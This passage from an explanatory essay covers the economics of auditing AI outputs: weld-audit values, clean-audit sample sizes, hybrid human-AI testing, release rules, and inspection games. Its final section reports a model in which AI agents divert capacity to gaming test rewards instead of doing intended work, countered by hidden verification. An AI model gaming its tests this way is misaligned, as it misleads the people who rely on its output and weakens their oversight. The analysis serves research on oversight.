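| Welds audited | Faulty welds needed before she stops trusting the system | Value for 100 later welds | Cost at $3,000 each | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $22,000 | $3,000 | $19,000 |
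| 10 | 2 | $127,000 | $30,000 | $97,000 |
| 30 | 3 | $226,000 | $90,000 | $136,000 |
| 100 | 8 | $278,000 | $300,000 | −$22,000 |

No audit is worth the full $280,000, because a sample can be misleading. If the true rate is 17 per cent, a sample of ten welds will include fewer than two faulty ones 47 per cent of the time, in which case the manager will keep trusting the system. If only ten later welds depended on the result, no audit would be worth its price.

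The value of knowing the error rate also depends on her other options for each later weld. If she could inspect each one for $3,000, she should do so at either error rate, so knowing the rate would be worth nothing. If each inspection cost $9,000, she should skip it at an error rate of 2 per cent and buy it at 17 per cent, and knowing the rate would be worth $4,320 per weld.

### Future patients and future claims

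Health economists make the same adjustment when they value a clinical trial. They multiply the value of perfect information for one patient by the number of patients the answer will affect while it remains useful. *Interpretation of the Expected Value of Perfect Information and Research Recommendations* (Thorn, Coast and Andronis, 2015) reviewed 86 studies that calculated this population value. Those that gave a time frame assumed the information would stay useful for 1 to 30 years, and 38 of them chose 10 years.

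The population value is only an upper limit on what further research is worth, but just seven of the 86 studies calculated the value of sample information, and few reported the cost of a trial. Thorn and colleagues found that studies were more likely than not to recommend further research when the population value exceeded about £1.5 million. But the reported trial costs ranged from about £172,000 to £17.5 million, so no single threshold could suit all the studies.

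An AI system may produce many future claims, but the information from an audit can go out of date within months. If the vendor replaces the weld classifier after 20 of the hundred welds, the 30-weld audit is worth $45,000 but still costs $90,000.

### How many clean audits it takes

The manager's calculation relies on her belief that only two error rates are possible. Under that belief, ten sound welds in a row are enough to lower the chance of the 17 per cent rate from 20 to 4.5 per cent. A company that wants evidence that doesn't rely on such a belief needs a much longer record.

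If the error rate is *q*, the chance that *k* independent audits all find no error is (1 − *q*)^*k*. To support the claim that the rate is below *q* at 95 per cent confidence, the company needs enough error-free audits to bring that chance to 5 per cent or less, or about 3/*q* audits. Lijo applies this to the analyst who should stop checking AI-drafted briefs once fewer than about 0.85 per cent contain an error. She would need to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

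Many good systems would fail this test. If a system's true failure rate were half the limit, all 352 drafts would be clean only 22 per cent of the time. A company can allow one failure, but then needs about 560 audits to support the same claim.

The manager should stop buying $3,000 inspections when fewer than one approved weld in sixty is faulty. She needs 179 clean inspections to support a fault rate that low, which would cost $537,000. But while her *p* is 0.95, each inspection is worth its fee anyway, so she can collect the evidence at no extra cost by keeping the results. A company that already checks every claim should record the outcomes for the same reason.

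### When the record stops applying

The 3/*q* rule assumes that the next claim is drawn from the same source as the audited ones. An updated model is a different source. It may be more accurate on average and still do worse on corroded welds, and the old record would not show it. A new kind of task is also a different source, even if the model stays the same, since 352 clean briefs about company filings provide little evidence about the accuracy of briefs on drug trials.

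Some earlier checks can still be used after an AI system is updated. An inspected weld is sound or faulty whichever model assesses the photographs, so the manager can run the new model on the old images and compare its answers with the inspectors' findings. This works as long as the developer didn't train the new model on those findings. If the manager only inspected welds that the old model had approved, she also needs to inspect some that only the new one approves. For written answers, an expert has to start again, because the new model will write different ones.

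### Testing a whole population with cheap scores

An audit costs less if a second AI system does part of the judging. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for questions like the manager's, in which the share of items with some property is one of two values. For example, a company might ask whether 10 or 20 per cent of its chatbot's answers break a safety rule.

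Suppose an AI judge recognises 80 per cent of bad answers and 80 per cent of good ones. It will flag 26 per cent of all answers if 10 per cent are bad, and 32 per cent if 20 per cent are bad. With enough scores, the company can tell these two cases apart without human help, provided it knows the judge's error rates. A human label is more informative but costs more. It adds most where the AI's score leaves the most doubt. In this example, a human label on a flagged answer provides, on average, more than five times as much evidence as one on an unflagged answer.

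The method, called SCALE, keeps a running likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses. For each answer, it uses the evidence so far to choose whether to ask a human, ask the AI, or ask the AI and then decide from its report whether to ask a human too. It stops when the ratio is extreme enough to keep both kinds of mistake within preset limits. If the answers run out first, it applies a conventional test that the company chose beforehand.

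Ham and colleagues simulated this example with a 1 per cent limit on each kind of mistake. Collecting an answer and scoring it by AI each cost 1 unit. When a human label cost 10 units, the combined method cost 1,093 units on average, 36 per cent less than the 1,718 for human labels alone. AI scores alone cost 2,021. The combined method saved nothing over human labels alone when a label cost 2 units, or over AI scores alone when a label cost 50.

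These results come from simulations in which every assumption holds: items are independent, humans never err, and the company knows how often the AI judge is wrong. Ham and colleagues relax the last assumption by estimating the judge's error rates from a pilot sample that both the AI and a human label, and they require stronger evidence to allow for errors in those estimates. The pilot can be expensive when bad answers are rare, because it must contain enough of them to measure how often the judge misses one. The test also covers only the overall share of answers that break the rule, so the company still doesn't know which ones do.

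### Deciding which answers to release

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, address that second problem. In their setting, one AI model answers a question and another scores the answer from 0 to 1 and suggests corrections. The first model can then try again. A release rule sets a minimum score and a maximum number of attempts. If no answer reaches the minimum score within that limit, the question goes to a human expert.

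To choose a rule, the company runs the system on pilot questions. It randomly assigns each question a minimum score, and experts judge the first answer that reaches that score. For each candidate rule, the company counts how many of these answers the rule would have released and how many of those were wrong. It approves a rule only if one with an error rate at the company's limit would be unlikely to make so few errors. The test is stricter than it would be for a single rule, because with thirty candidates a bad rule could easily pass the usual test by luck. Among the approved rules, the company picks the one that releases the most answers. If it can't approve any, experts handle everything.

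The procedure limits the chance of choosing a rule that exceeds the error limit, even if the AI's scores are unreliable. It requires that both models stay fixed, that the pilot questions represent later ones, and that expert judgements define what counts as correct.

Cho and Sun tested this method on 8,495 questions about financial reports, with a 5 per cent error limit and a 10 per cent allowed chance of choosing a rule that exceeded it. With 1,000 judged answers, the selected rules released an average of 2.5 per cent of new answers without review. With 5,000, they released 24.2 per cent. About 1.2 per cent of the released answers were wrong in both cases. The AI had not improved, but the company had enough evidence to release more of its answers. A simpler policy, which released an answer after three or five consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95, released 77 to 87 per cent of answers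 but exceeded the error limit every time.

On a harder set of questions, 800 judged answers weren't enough to approve any rule at the 5 per cent limit, although the best rule had an error rate of about 1.5 per cent in the calibration data. The required number of judgements grows with the inverse square of the gap between a rule's true error rate and the limit. In one simulation, reducing the gap from five percentage points to one raised the number of judgements required from 600 to 16,300.

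If judging a pilot answer takes as long as the review that a released answer avoids, the system must handle about 20,700 further questions before the avoided reviews save as much time as the 5,000 judgements took. That number is lower if experts would have reviewed the pilot answers anyway. The real error rate could be higher than in the study, because the study's labels came from corrected benchmark grading rather than a panel of experts. The study also left out 377 questions whose answers were uncertain, and a working system would still have to handle questions like these.

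### Claimants who respond to checks

The weld classifier makes the same errors whether or not anyone inspects its work, but people who profit from false claims may behave differently when they expect an inspection. Suppose the company pays a contractor to examine each weld in person. The contractor could save $1,000 (*G*) by skipping the visit and having an AI system write the report from old photographs. If the manager rechecks the weld and discovers the deception, the contractor loses the $1,000 and also pays a $9,000 penalty (*F*).

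If she rechecks a random share *r* of reports, skipping a visit earns the contractor (1 − *r*)*G* − *rF* on average. This stops being profitable when

*r* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *F*),

which is 10 per cent here. At exactly 10 per cent the contractor is indifferent, so she should recheck slightly more often. At $3,000 a recheck, that costs about $300 per report. A genuine inspection is worth $9,000 more to her than trusting the AI system at *p* = 0.95, so the rechecks are an excellent purchase.

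Rechecks that successfully deter false reports find nothing, so a clean record doesn't show that they are unnecessary. After 500 clean rechecks, the manager might conclude that the next report is almost certainly genuine and that, by the formula for a single claim, checking it is worth nothing. But *p* was high because the contractor expected to be checked. If she cancels the rechecks, the contractor has a strong incentive to stop visiting, and the record no longer predicts whether its reports are genuine, just as it wouldn't after a model update. She should therefore compare what happens with and without the whole policy of rechecking.

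The selection has to be unpredictable, or the contractor will visit only the tanks it expects her to recheck. If a recheck detects a skipped visit only half the time, she has to recheck twice as many tanks. She also has to be able to collect the penalty, and one way to ensure that is a deposit, like the one considered for curl's bug reports. New York's gunshot contract has no penalty for a false alert, so *F* is zero and the formula requires a check on every alert.

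### Checking only the claims that pay

Checks don't have to be random. Economists call the problem "costly state verification", a term from Townsend's (1979) *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*. In his model, each person's income is random and known only to that person unless someone bears the cost of verifying it. People agree beforehand when they will submit to verification and what they will then pay.

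Townsend offers this as one explanation for simple debt. If a lender took a share of a borrower's profits, the borrower would gain by understating them, so the lender would have to check the accounts constantly. If the borrower instead owes a fixed sum, she gains nothing by lying about her profits as long as she pays it. The lender needs to check the accounts only when the borrower says she can't pay.

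The same reasoning applies if the manager's contractor also earns $20,000 for every weld it replaces. The contractor then gains by calling a sound weld faulty, so she should focus her checks on reports that recommend a replacement. Reporting that a weld is sound earns no such payment, but she still needs random rechecks to make sure that someone visited.

### When the manager can't commit to checking

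Both schemes depend on the manager keeping her promise to recheck. Once the contractor is honest, she spends $3,000 on each recheck and learns nothing new, so she would rather skip it. A contractor that foresees this will start to cheat, and she will have to check again to keep it honest. Game theorists call this an inspection game, in which neither side can settle on a fixed choice.

In equilibrium, the manager and the contractor each act unpredictably, at rates that leave the other indifferent. The manager still checks 10 per cent of reports, and the contractor cheats just often enough to make a check worth its cost. If catching a false report is worth $9,000 to the manager, and the penalty goes to someone else, one report in three is false. The cheating then costs her an average of $3,000 per report, ten times what the promised checks would have cost. Raising the penalty wouldn't reduce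 the cheating, because she would check less often.

A company can avoid this by taking the decision away from the manager. It could write the recheck rate into the contract, select the reports at random, and give the budget to a department that can spend it only on rechecks.

### Whether firms buy too little verification

An AI system can also have something to gain if its training rewards it for passing tests instead of doing the intended work. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which firms' AI agents divert some of their computing capacity to earning such rewards. Diverting more raises the probability of a loss that hits every firm. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden software tests, which reduces the reward an agent gets for merely appearing to succeed.

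Pinter finds that owners may buy too little or too much verification, because each ignores how her checks affect other firms. Her checks help protect those firms, and ignoring this leads her to buy too little. But when all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, the firms compete harder for employees, and wages rise. Useful work then earns less profit, which makes diversion more attractive to every agent that gives some weight to profit. Ignoring this effect leads her to buy too much. If there were no risk of a common loss, owners would buy slightly too much verification. With that risk, whether they buy too much or too little depends on which effect is larger.

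In the one-sector version of the model, it is always beneficial for all firms to move a little money from AI capacity to verification. Useful output stays about the same, while diversion and the risk of a common loss both fall. This theoretical result applies to small changes from what owners would choose for themselves. Its practical importance depends on how likely AI agents are to cause losses across many firms, and Pinter had only rough estimates of that likelihood from four language models.
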